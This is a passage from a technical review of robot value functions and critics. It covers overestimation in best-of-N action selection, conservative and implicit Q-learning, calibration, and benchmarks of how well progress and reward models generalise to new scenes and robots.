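Choosing the highest estimate doesn't favour errors that all candidates share. If a critic overrates every grasp by 0.1 because the kitchen is unusually bright, the ranking doesn't change. Errors also do little harm when one candidate is far better than the rest. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, show that taking the maximum adds no bias if the error ranges of the best and second-best actions don't overlap, and adds the most if all actions are equally good. They expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements are about equally useful, and a small one in games with few good moves. Robot arms are closer to the navigation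 case, because samples from a single VLA are often nearly identical.

The premise about unfamiliar actions is weak for a critic like QT-Opt's, which learned from hundreds of thousands of varied attempts. It also fails if training is designed to give unfamiliar actions low values, as in several methods below. The premise about choosing the maximum holds only loosely at a high softmax temperature, because the program often chooses an action with a lower estimate.

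### How large the error becomes

Suppose several candidate actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.56σ for two candidates, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred. With a true value of 0.8 and σ = 0.05, the highest of ten estimates averages 0.88. Choosing that action doesn't make the robot perform worse, because all ten are equally good. But the inflated estimate matters if a program compares it with a threshold or uses it as a training target.

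When the errors differ in size, the robot can also choose a worse action. Suppose nine familiar grasps each have a true value of 0.8 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, while one unfamiliar grasp has a true value of 0.3 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest of the nine familiar estimates averages 0.87. To exceed it, the unfamiliar grasp needs an error of about +0.57, or 1.4 standard deviations, which happens in about 8% of decisions. Over 50 independent decisions, the robot has a 98% chance of choosing the bad grasp at least once.

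Across all ten candidates, the estimates and the true values both average 0.75, so a check on the full set would find no bias. For the chosen candidate, the estimate averages 0.89 and the true value 0.76. When the bad grasp is chosen, its estimate averages 1.05, which is impossible for a probability of success. A final layer that squeezes the output between 0 and 1, like QT-Opt's, would hide this warning sign without changing the order of the candidates.

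More candidates make the problem worse, even if the share of unfamiliar ones stays at one in ten.

| Candidates | Unfamiliar ones | Chance that an unfamiliar one is chosen | Average true value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | – | 10% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 8% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 5 | 28% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 10 | 46% | 0.57 |

With a hundred candidates, the critic does much worse than a random choice. The example is harsher than reality in that the familiar grasps are all equally good, so there is little to gain from choosing well. It also treats decisions as independent, whereas a real critic that overrates a pinch in one camera image will probably overrate it in the next, so some attempts will avoid the error and others will repeat it many times.

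### When the highest estimate becomes a training target

Temporal-difference learning can put the same maximum into the critic's own targets:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

An overestimate in one situation then raises the target for the situation before it. With ten equally good actions at every step, σ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the bias accumulated over ten successive updates is 0.59. The true value of a guaranteed success ten steps away is 0.60, so the estimate is almost 1.2.

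Thrun and Schwartz calculated the bias for errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. With n equally good actions, one update adds γε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, where γ is the discount factor. In an unfavourable but possible case, a 60-step task with five actions requires ε to stay below 0.0094 if the reward for success is 1. Such a task lasts only one second for a robot that acts 60 times a second. They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Their best learning method failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, and one type of network often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, although no attempt could earn more than 1.

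Many robot policies are separate networks that move towards actions with higher Q, so no explicit maximum appears in the target. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove under mild assumptions that this arrangement overestimates too. They describe a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the policy shifts towards it, and the next targets then include the inflated value. They also show how leftover errors add up. If δ is the amount by which an estimate misses its target at each step, the critic learns

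$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\Big]$$

and therefore includes all later errors along with the rewards. On two simulated walking robots, they compared the average estimate over 10,000 situations with the returns of 1,000 actual episodes and found a clear overestimate.

A robot that keeps practising can correct some of these overestimates. If it tries the overrated pinch and drops the mug, training on the new recording lowers the estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that offline learning lacks this correction, because the data never show what the overrated action would have done. RECAP uses Monte Carlo regression, which does not use the maximum to compute its targets.

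### Comparing several critics

One remedy is to let one critic choose the action and another supply its value. If their errors are independent, the second critic has no particular reason to overrate the first one's choice. The method comes from van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, who also showed that it can underestimate instead. Fujimoto and colleagues found that two critics trained on the same data are not independent enough for this, and use the lower of the two estimates:

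$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

If two critics have independent errors of size σ, the lower of their estimates is on average 0.56σ below the true value. Using the lower estimate therefore reduces values most where the critics are least accurate. In the example with nine familiar grasps and one unfamiliar grasp, ranking grasps by the lower estimate cuts bad choices from 8% to about 1%.

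Fujimoto and colleagues accept the underestimates because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the error doesn't spread through later targets. However, a robot that avoids a good grasp because it is underrated collects no evidence that the grasp works.

An *ensemble* extends the idea to more critics. The program can score each action by the average of k estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation:

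$$Q_{\text{cautious}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) - \kappa\,\text{std}\big(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_k(s,a)\big)$$

A larger κ makes the robot more cautious, but the method relies on the critics disagreeing when they are wrong. If none of the recordings contains a wet mug, all five critics may give the rim pinch a high value, and their small spread will make this wrong estimate look reliable. The computation needed depends on the critic's size. Five copies of the V-GPS critic would together have less than 2% as many parameters as OpenVLA, but five copies of a 7-billion-parameter verifier would be hard to run on a robot.

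### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) builds the caution into training. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to the usual temporal-difference error:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The first term lowers the estimates for actions that the current policy π would take, the second raises those for actions in the dataset D, and the last keeps the estimates near their targets y. The factor α sets the strength of the penalty. For a single situation with fixed targets, the solution is

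$$Q(s,a) = y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\beta}(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour that produced the data. An action loses value if the policy takes it more often than the recordings do. The table applies this to three grasps with α = 0.1.

| Grasp | Share in the recordings | Share under the policy | Target | Estimate with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the body | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
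| By the rim | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| By the handle | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

CQL's penalty makes the handle grasp, rather than the rim grasp, the action with the highest value. This prevents a mistake if the rim grasp's estimate of 0.90 was an error caused by too few recordings. But the size of the penalty depends only on how common an action is, so CQL would rank the handle grasp higher even if the rim grasp really were the best.

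Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the policy's average estimated value below its true value, with high probability. Single estimates can still be too high, as the handle grasp shows. In their tests, CQL often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. But too much caution reduces performance. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random movements for two simulated walking and running tasks, and it performed worse as the random share grew. The penalty pulls the policy towards whatever is common in the data, and most of the data in those mixtures was poor.

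A second problem appears when the robot starts practising again. Suppose a good grasp succeeds 80% of the time, but CQL has pushed its estimate down to 0.2. The robot then happens to try a clumsy grasp that succeeds 40% of the time. The new data bring that grasp's estimate to a realistic 0.4, so the policy switches to it and succeeds less often. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this kind of decline in a simulated pick-and-place task in *Cal-QL*. The policy's success rate dropped when practice began and recovered only as the estimates rose to a realistic scale.

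Their remedy changes one term of the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]$$

$V^\mu$ is the value of a reference policy μ, usually the one that collected the data, and Cal-QL estimates it directly from the recorded returns. Once an estimate falls to this value, the penalty stops lowering it. With a reference value of 0.5, the good grasp keeps at least about 0.5 and the clumsy one no longer looks better. Cal-QL beat the earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks that combined recorded data with later practice.

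The lower limit also prevents the penalty from fully correcting overestimates of bad actions. If the rim pinch has a true value of 0.3, the penalty stops at the reference value of 0.5 and leaves an overestimate of 0.2. The ranking is still right as long as the good candidates stay above the reference. V-GPS and *FM-Steer* both train their critics with Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues chose for V-GPS because one critic had to score actions from several policies. Cal-QL did not remove the problem. In simulation, V-GPS still became less successful when the number of candidates rose from 50 to 100.

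The supplement to *FM-Steer* maps the critic's estimates for many candidate actions on the LIBERO benchmark. The demonstrator's actions always lie in regions with high estimates but not at the highest points, and the supplement presents this as evidence that the critic has not simply memorised the demonstrations. However, the map would look the same if the highest points were overestimates. Checking whether they are would require executing the actions at those points and counting the successes.

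### Learning only from recorded actions

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids asking the critic about unseen actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train V and Q together with two losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

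The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when Q is below V. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, so V is the average over the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, cases where Q exceeds V count nine times as much as cases where Q is below V, which pushes V towards the value of the better actions. If three equally common grasps have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, V is 0.53 at τ = 0.5 and 0.80 at τ = 0.9, and it approaches 0.9 as τ approaches 1. A high τ therefore brings V close to the maximum over the recorded actions without a search over untried ones.

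The two losses let IQL distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes. The fast lift of a wet mug from the previous section leads to a situation worth 0.95 in 30% of cases and 0.30 in the rest. Applying the lopsided loss directly to those outcomes at τ = 0.9 would value the lift at 0.82. IQL averages over the outcomes first, which gives the correct value of 0.50, and applies the lopsided loss only when comparing actions.

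This makes IQL stronger than estimating the value of past behaviour, because it can join the good start of one attempt to the good end of another. Choosing τ involves the same trade-off as before, since a low τ keeps the estimate close to the average of the data, while a high τ favours recorded actions whose Q happens to be too high. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore also take the lower of two Q-functions.

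The protection ends at run time, when best-of-N selection uses the critic to score newly sampled actions. IQL's training does not lower the values of unfamiliar actions, which may explain why the success rate of V-GPS fell more with IQL than with Cal-QL when the number of candidates grew to a hundred.

### Limiting the candidates

A program can also avoid giving the critic unfamiliar actions to score. V-GPS and *RoboMonkey* both do this by scoring only actions close to the policy's own samples. In the grasp example, removing the one unfamiliar candidate prevents all the bad choices. However, the robot then can't find a better action than the best sample.

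This protection depends on the critic having been trained on actions like the policy's, but the two networks may have learned from different data. When Kwok and colleagues combined V-GPS with OpenVLA on unfamiliar objects and instructions, the critic brought no improvement, even though every candidate was a normal OpenVLA action. Training the critic on the policy's own attempts reduces this mismatch but makes the critic specific to that policy.

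### A correct probability and a correct order

The remedies above change both the scale and the order of the estimates. A critic is *calibrated* if 80% of the cases it values at 0.8 succeed. It *ranks* well if, given two actions in the same situation, it scores the better one higher. In the next table, the policy uses both grasps equally often.

| Grasp | True chance of success | Critic A | Critic B |
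|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, around the body | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Pinch at the rim | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 |

Critic A is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed, but it can't help the robot choose a grasp. Critic B always leads to the better grasp, but the arm would never move under a rule that stops it when the critic's estimate of success is below 50%.

An ordinary training method can lead to critic B's problem. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) train a small network as a verifier to tell steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones, using equal amounts of both. If a policy succeeds in 90% of attempts and all attempts are the same length, a step that is equally common in successes and failures gets a score of 0.5, although the robot goes on to succeed 90% of the time. The log-odds are too low by the same amount for every action,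 so the ranking of actions is unaffected.

An engineer can correct critic B by recording how often actions with each score succeed and converting the scores to those success rates. This doesn't work for critic A, because its two scores are identical. The recordings also have to include actions that the robot selected by score, because estimates that are right on average over all candidates can be too high for the selected ones. In the earlier example with ten grasps, they were too high by 0.13 on average.

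In Cal-QL, "calibrated" means only that the average estimate for the policy is at least as high as the value of the reference policy. This is a weaker condition than matching estimates to success rates, so an output of 0.8 from a Cal-QL critic does not imply success in 80% of cases.

### How many candidates help

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied the number of candidates, and some measured how far the selected action was from a demonstrator's. By this measure, Kwok and colleagues found that V-GPS's critic made worse choices once it had more than eight candidates, while another verifier's choices were still improving at 64. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), the error was 0.166 with one candidate, 0.155 with two, 0.149 with four and 0.147 with sixteen, so about nine tenths of the reduction came from the first four. However, an action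 close to the demonstrator's does not guarantee success.

*Do What You Say* (2025) measured success instead. A vision-language model checked which candidate sequence of actions matched the robot's stated plan. Going from one candidate to ten raised success by 15% on difficult combinations of tasks, with smaller gains from each further candidate. The paper attributes the shrinking gains to occasional mistakes by the verifier and, more fundamentally, to batches that contained no workable sequence.

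Park and colleagues compared five ways of choosing among the same samples from π0 on LIBERO-Long. A single sample succeeded 83.5% of the time.

| How the program chooses | 4 candidates | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical of the samples | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |
| Highest confidence of the policy | 82.0% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| Most similar to the training data | 84.2% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
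| Success classifier, ordinary training | 82.8% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| DIVER | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

Choosing the most typical sample worked best with eight candidates and did worse than taking a single sample with 16 and 32, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Favouring familiar actions in this way is cautious but uses no estimate of success, and it added little. DIVER kept improving up to 32 candidates, and its gain of 5.8 points is nearly three standard errors if the three repeated runs count as separate attempts.

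DIVER gives more weight in training to moments when the policy's samples differ, such as just before a grasp. While the arm moves through free space, the samples are so similar that it hardly matters which one is chosen. On RoboCasa, choosing at random among 16 samples gained only about one percentage point over taking a single sample, so most of DIVER's benefit there came from the scores.

The contrast with V-GPS is consistent with the premise about unfamiliar actions. Park and colleagues trained their verifier on successes and failures of the same policy at the same tasks, so most candidates resembled its training data. V-GPS's critic was trained without labelled failures or attempts by the policies whose actions it scored. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, and 32 candidates may be too few to expose DIVER's errors.

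On a real Franka arm, π0.5 succeeded in 56 of 96 attempts alone, 63 with an ordinary success classifier and 69 with DIVER. The overall gain is about two standard errors, but the six extra successes over the ordinary classifier could easily be due to chance. The team used 16 candidates throughout these trials, so we can't tell from them at what number of candidates the gains would stop on the arm.

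## How well value estimates carry over to new objects, scenes and robots

Park and colleagues tested DIVER on the tasks that had supplied its training data, and Amin and colleagues tested π\*0.6 where it had practised. A robot in everyday use will encounter mugs, kitchens and instructions that are missing from its training data. Its critic will help with these only if it *generalises*, meaning that its value estimates stay accurate on them.

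The true value of a situation depends on the reward, the physics and the policy, but the critic receives only images, joint readings and an instruction. A change can alter the images without affecting the true value, or alter the true value with little effect on the images.

### Six kinds of change

| Change | Example | Images | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A blue mug instead of a white one | Different | Same |
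| Object shape and physics | A familiar mug with a film of soap | Almost the same | Lower |
| Scene layout and camera | A lower camera, so the gripper hides the mug | Different | Same |
| Instruction | "Put the mug in the sink" instead of "on the shelf" | Same | Different |
| Robot body | A gripper with shorter fingers | Slightly different | Different |
| Policy | A policy that cannot pick up a dropped mug | Same | Lower |

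Appearance includes colour, texture and lighting. A network that has already learned from millions of internet photos has a good chance of treating blue and white mugs alike. It can still learn a shortcut from the robot data. If most failed attempts took place in the evening, the critic may give low values to dark images. (Safety filters face the same problem, and a later section covers a test with new bag colours.)

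A new shape, such as a mug without a handle, is visible in the images, but soap on a mug may not be. Suppose a pinch at the rim succeeds 90% of the time on dry mugs and 30% on soapy ones, and one mug in ten is soapy. If the images look identical, the best possible estimate of the pinch's success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. This is correct on average but far too high for soapy mugs, which need a firm grip around the body. More data would not help, as with the still images of sushi.

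When a robot is placing a mug on a shelf, moving the camera does not change the robot's chance of success, but it can hide the visual information needed to estimate that chance. Training on many camera views helps the value function handle an unusual angle, but not a view blocked by the gripper. Moving the shelf, however, can lower the true value, because a longer reach can make the task harder.

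A new instruction changes the reward. The critic can adjust its value estimates if it learned during training to base them on the instruction. If every recording from a kitchen shows a mug going onto the shelf, the critic can fit the data without using the instruction. It will then give a high value to putting the mug on the shelf even when someone asks for it to go in the sink.

An estimate of progress has a fair chance of working on a new robot, because a mug on a shelf looks much the same whichever arm put it there. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* lists what makes this transfer hard, including different joints, contacts, viewpoints and feasible movements. An action value has a further problem, because the same seven-number action can command different movements on two arms.

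A change of policy affects values but not progress estimates, as the dropped-mug example in the first section showed. Most of the general-purpose models below estimate progress or grade outcomes, so their results provide little evidence about how well value estimates carry over to a new policy.

### Generative Value Learning and its shuffled frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a general vision-language model could judge progress on a task without any training on robots. In its method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives a description of the task and thirty frames from a recording, and estimates how complete the task is in each frame. The paper calls these estimates "values", but they are progress estimates as the first section uses the term.

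When the frames were in chronological order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The team therefore kept the first frame in place and shuffled the rest, which forced the model to use their content. When the first frame was shuffled too, the model often could not distinguish a video of a mug going onto a shelf from the same video in reverse.

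The team scored the estimates with a new measure, *value-order correlation*, which is their rank correlation with the true order of the frames in a successful attempt. It is 1 if the estimates rise throughout, 0 if they are unrelated to time and −1 if they fall throughout. On a sample from Google's RT-1 dataset, GVL averaged 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model judged each frame separately. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median was only 0.12. One solved example in the prompt raised it to 0.37, and videos of people doing the task also helped.

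Poor camera views were a clear weakness. DROID recordings scored −0.01 on average, and Ma and colleagues found that in many of the low-scoring ones, the camera missed the motion or something hid the object.

Using GVL to weight recorded actions when training policies for seven real tasks gave no clear overall gain over ordinary imitation. With ten trials per task, the weighted policies scored about 40 points out of 70 and ordinary imitation scored 37.5. Weighting made the robot worse at opening a drawer and removing gears. In both tasks the overhead camera showed too little detail, and the value-order correlation was below 0.2.

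### What a clock would score

Suppose a critic ignores the images and outputs the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Its estimates rise in perfect order on every successful attempt, but they rise identically on every failed one, so they can't be used to tell success from failure.

By contrast, a perfect success detector outputs 0 until the mug stands on the shelf and 1 afterwards. If only the last of ten frames shows success, its first nine outputs are equal, and the correlation between its outputs and time is only 0.52.

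| Test | Clock | Perfect success detector |
|---|---|---|
| Order of frames in a successful attempt | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Same attempt, forwards and then backwards | 0 | 0.52 |
| Successes with a higher final score than failures | 0% | 100% |

The test in the middle row comes from Liu and colleagues, who play a recording of a successful attempt forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. A good critic's estimates should rise and then fall. The clock's estimates rise throughout, so it scores +1 on the first half and −1 on the second.

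A trained model's value estimates can follow elapsed time while barely distinguishing successes from failures. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on a dataset of 11,000 robot successes and failures. The correlation between the model's estimates and elapsed time reached 0.73, but its final scores for successes and failures differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

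To test whether a critic separates good attempts from bad ones, the same team compares pairs of attempts at the same task with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The clock gets 0 because all its final scores tie.

A model can rank attempts correctly and still score them inaccurately, so *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each score with a human-checked grade from 1 to 5 and reports the average error. The equivalent test for a value in the strict sense is calibration, described in the previous section.

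The most direct test of a critic is whether a robot improves when it uses it. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the final success of policies trained with it. However, they used only three tasks, and many of the reward models were checkpoints from the same training run. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a policy's success also depends on its starting point, its exploration and the learning algorithm. A strong algorithm can therefore make a mediocre critic look good.

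### General-purpose models of 2025 and 2026

After GVL, several groups trained models specifically to judge robots' performance. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from a small set of demonstrations and imitated failures by playing parts of the videos backwards. They report scores up to 2.4 times those of earlier models on unseen tasks, and a fivefold improvement in the policies of a real two-armed robot.

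*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces VLAC, a model that compares two images and estimates how much progress was made between them. It learned from more than 3,000 hours of human video, 1,200 hours of public robot data and 15 hours of its developers' own recordings. The paper claims strong generalisation to unseen tasks and environments.

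RoboReward, the model from Lee's team, grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Its 45,072 training examples come mostly from successful demonstrations, so the team created failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For instance, a video of the arm putting a pepper into a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is changed to "place the pepper on the shelf".

Robometer learned from over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. It estimates progress in each frame and learns to pick the better of two attempts. These comparisons make it possible to train on failed attempts without deciding how much progress each frame shows.

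Liang and Korkmaz's team tested all these models on recordings from three universities. None of the scenes appear in any model's training data, and three of the six types of body, which include human hands, are absent from Robometer's. (The paper gives the number of recordings as 976 in the text and 571 in a table.)

| Model | Training on robot data | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
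| GVL, with GPT-5 mini | None added | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| VLAC, 8 billion parameters | About 300,000 recordings | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ReWiND's network | Robometer's million recordings | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 45,000 examples | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's 45,000 examples | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | A million recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 |

ReWiND's network also has the clock problem. Its estimates rise somewhat with time but rank attempts only slightly better than chance. VLAC's scores do not match its developers' claim. A rival team ran the test, but a single unfavourable set-up is unlikely to explain the scores, because VLAC also came last in a benchmark by Liu's group, described below.

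Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 examples whose task descriptions were absent from the training data, though the examples came from the same collections of robots and scenes. RoboReward had the lowest average error, 0.67 grades, just ahead of GPT-5 mini with 0.69. Errors varied so much between sets of recordings that an engineer with a new robot can't rely on the average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by 0.37 grades on one laboratory's recordings and 1.49 on another's, and RoboReward was wrong by 1.39 on recordings from a two-armed robot in Tokyo.

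*RoboValue*, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, covers 35 two-armed tasks, 20 of them on real robots. It has separate tests for a new robot and for new lighting, backgrounds and clutter. Its recovery test uses recordings of the same initial mistake with three continuations, in which the robot ignores the mistake, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. A model gets credit for a recording only if its value estimates move in the right direction at every stage.

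The table shows part of the leaderboard for models that received no demonstration of the task. Scores can fall below zero.

| Model | Task state | Progress | Failure and recovery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 71.9 | 81.4 | 15.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.3 | 90.0 | 12.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.8 | 69.2 | 4.8 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5 | 66.9 | −2.2 | 38.0 |
| Robometer | 40.4 | 52.9 | 5.3 | 32.8 |
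| RoboReward, 8 billion | −9.5 | 42.8 | −13.2 | 1.8 |
| VLAC, 8 billion | 4.5 | 18.0 | −27.0 | −3.6 |

Flora, which grades the completion of tasks and steps, and the general-purpose models GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 all did far better at following progress than at judging mistakes and recoveries. Liu's team found these weaknesses in familiar settings as well as with new robots and new surroundings. RoboReward ranked first on its own benchmark but lower on *RoboValue*, partly because its developers trained it to grade finished attempts, while *RoboValue* tests estimates throughout an attempt.

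The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a third benchmark, which tests 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. It includes cases where the arm moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or undoes its earlier progress. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good training data, but their frame-by-frame estimates followed the course of the attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. Another part of the test left out the decisive camera view, and none of the 27 models' outputs indicated that there was too little evidence to judge.

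### What failures, more robots and larger networks add

Failed attempts make the clearest difference. Liang and Korkmaz's team trained three versions of Robometer and compared them on the new scenes.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
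| Plus comparisons with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Correlation with time hardly changed, but the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 66% to 77% and then 82%. The comparisons helped even before the team added real failures, because they included reversed videos and videos paired with the wrong instruction.

It is harder to judge how much such artificial failures help. When Lee and colleagues left them out of the training data, the average error of the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades. But much of that benchmark contains failures made by the same method. On the part with natural failures, which came from policies running on one type of robot, the error was 0.81 with artificial failures in training and 0.80 without. Lee's team concludes that natural failures from a single type of robot are too narrow for a general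 model. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that artificial failures prepare a model for natural ones on other robots.

The effect of more robots is also uncertain. Robometer's τ rose from 0.55 to 0.64 when its training data grew from 45,000 examples to a million recordings. The larger dataset has more robots, scenes and failures, so the gain could come from any of them. Training on more than twenty times as much data corrected only about one in five of the wrongly ordered pairs. Human video can also help, but not reliably. In Robometer's early experiments, training only on Epic-Kitchens, which shows people in varied and cluttered kitchens, improved judgements of robots, whereas training on EgoDex, another human video dataset, did not.

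Pretraining on internet images and text appears to matter a great deal. Without it, a network trained on the same robot data and objectives as Robometer reached a τ of only 0.01. That network also had 500 million parameters to Robometer's 4 billion, so its smaller size may explain part of the gap.

A larger pretrained model does not reliably estimate value better. RoboReward's larger version had a lower error than the smaller one on its own benchmark (0.67 compared with 0.85), but it was slightly worse on Robometer's new scenes (a τ of 0.47 compared with 0.50), and the two were nearly equal on *RoboValue*. GPT-5 mini made smaller errors than GPT-5 on Lee's benchmark. In *RoboValue*, RynnValue scored 29.6 with 4 billion parameters and 27.6 with 8 billion, while TOPReward gained only two points when its backbone grew from 8 to 32 billion. Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that adding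 successful demonstrations may not clarify the boundary between a success and a near miss.

### Whether critics transfer better than policies

It should be easier to recognise that a mug is on a shelf than to put it there, because a value function only has to assess the result, while the policy has to position a particular arm's gripper correctly on a particular mug.

Lee and colleagues gave a real WidowX arm two tasks in settings that neither the policy nor RoboReward had seen in training. The robot then practised the tasks, receiving a score for each attempt as its reward.

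| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's judgements were still useful where the policy almost always failed. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The gains over the original policy are too large to be luck, but the gap between RoboReward and a human judge is uncertain, especially for the drawer.

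Liang and Korkmaz's team used Robometer's scores to improve π0 on a Franka arm. Success on a single-step task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% using RoboReward's scores. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. This is the instruction failure listed in the table of changes.

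In both experiments, the models evaluated what had already happened. The evidence is weaker for action values, which have to predict what a movement will lead to. QT-Opt's critic handled unseen objects, but only for grasping, and V-GPS's critic did not improve OpenVLA's performance on unfamiliar objects and instructions. A mismatched critic can even make performance worse. In an experiment with deliberately difficult instructions, cited in the survey by Liang and colleagues, RoboMonkey's verifier cut π0's success in simulation to under a fifth.

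None of these experiments trained a policy and a critic on the same data and then measured how much the performance of each dropped under the same change. The experiments support the claim that a model can judge a result in settings where a policy cannot yet achieve it, but they don't show that predictions of future success transfer equally well.

### A universal critic and the limits of images

Optimists expect broad pretraining to produce one critic for all robots and tasks, and progress since 2024 gives them good reason. On the same new scenes, GVL's method has a τ of 0.19 and Robometer 0.64. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, has the best progress score among the models on *RoboValue* that received no demonstration. If recognising progress depends mainly on understanding scenes and instructions, it should keep improving as general models do.

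Sceptics reply that manipulation depends on contact and force, which cameras don't record. Liang and Korkmaz's team acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces, grasp stability or an object's flexibility, and that it may miss failures caused by these factors until they become visible. A larger model can't recover information that is absent from its input, as the soapy mug example shows.

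Some of this information becomes visible once the robot acts. A mug that slides a few millimetres during a slow lift is slippery, and a critic that uses recent images could lower its estimate before the mug falls. Force or touch sensors could detect the slip earlier. The critic would still need training data in which such signals come before failures, and the low recovery scores on *RoboValue* suggest that current models make poor use even of mistakes that the cameras record.

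The objection therefore matters most when a robot uses a value estimate to choose a grasp before touching the object. It matters much less when a model grades a finished attempt, provided that a camera shows the result, such as whether the mug is on the shelf or on the floor. A model can be useful for labelling training data years before one can reliably predict which grasp will hold.

Even a broadly trained model still gains a lot from local data. On the dataset of 11,000 successes and failures, Robometer ranked about 72% of pairs correctly without further training and 90% after fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on the same data without Robometer's earlier training, reached only about 55%. Broad training therefore helped Robometer, but 11,000 recordings are far more than most laboratories could collect for each new kitchen.

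## Harms that a value for task success does not count

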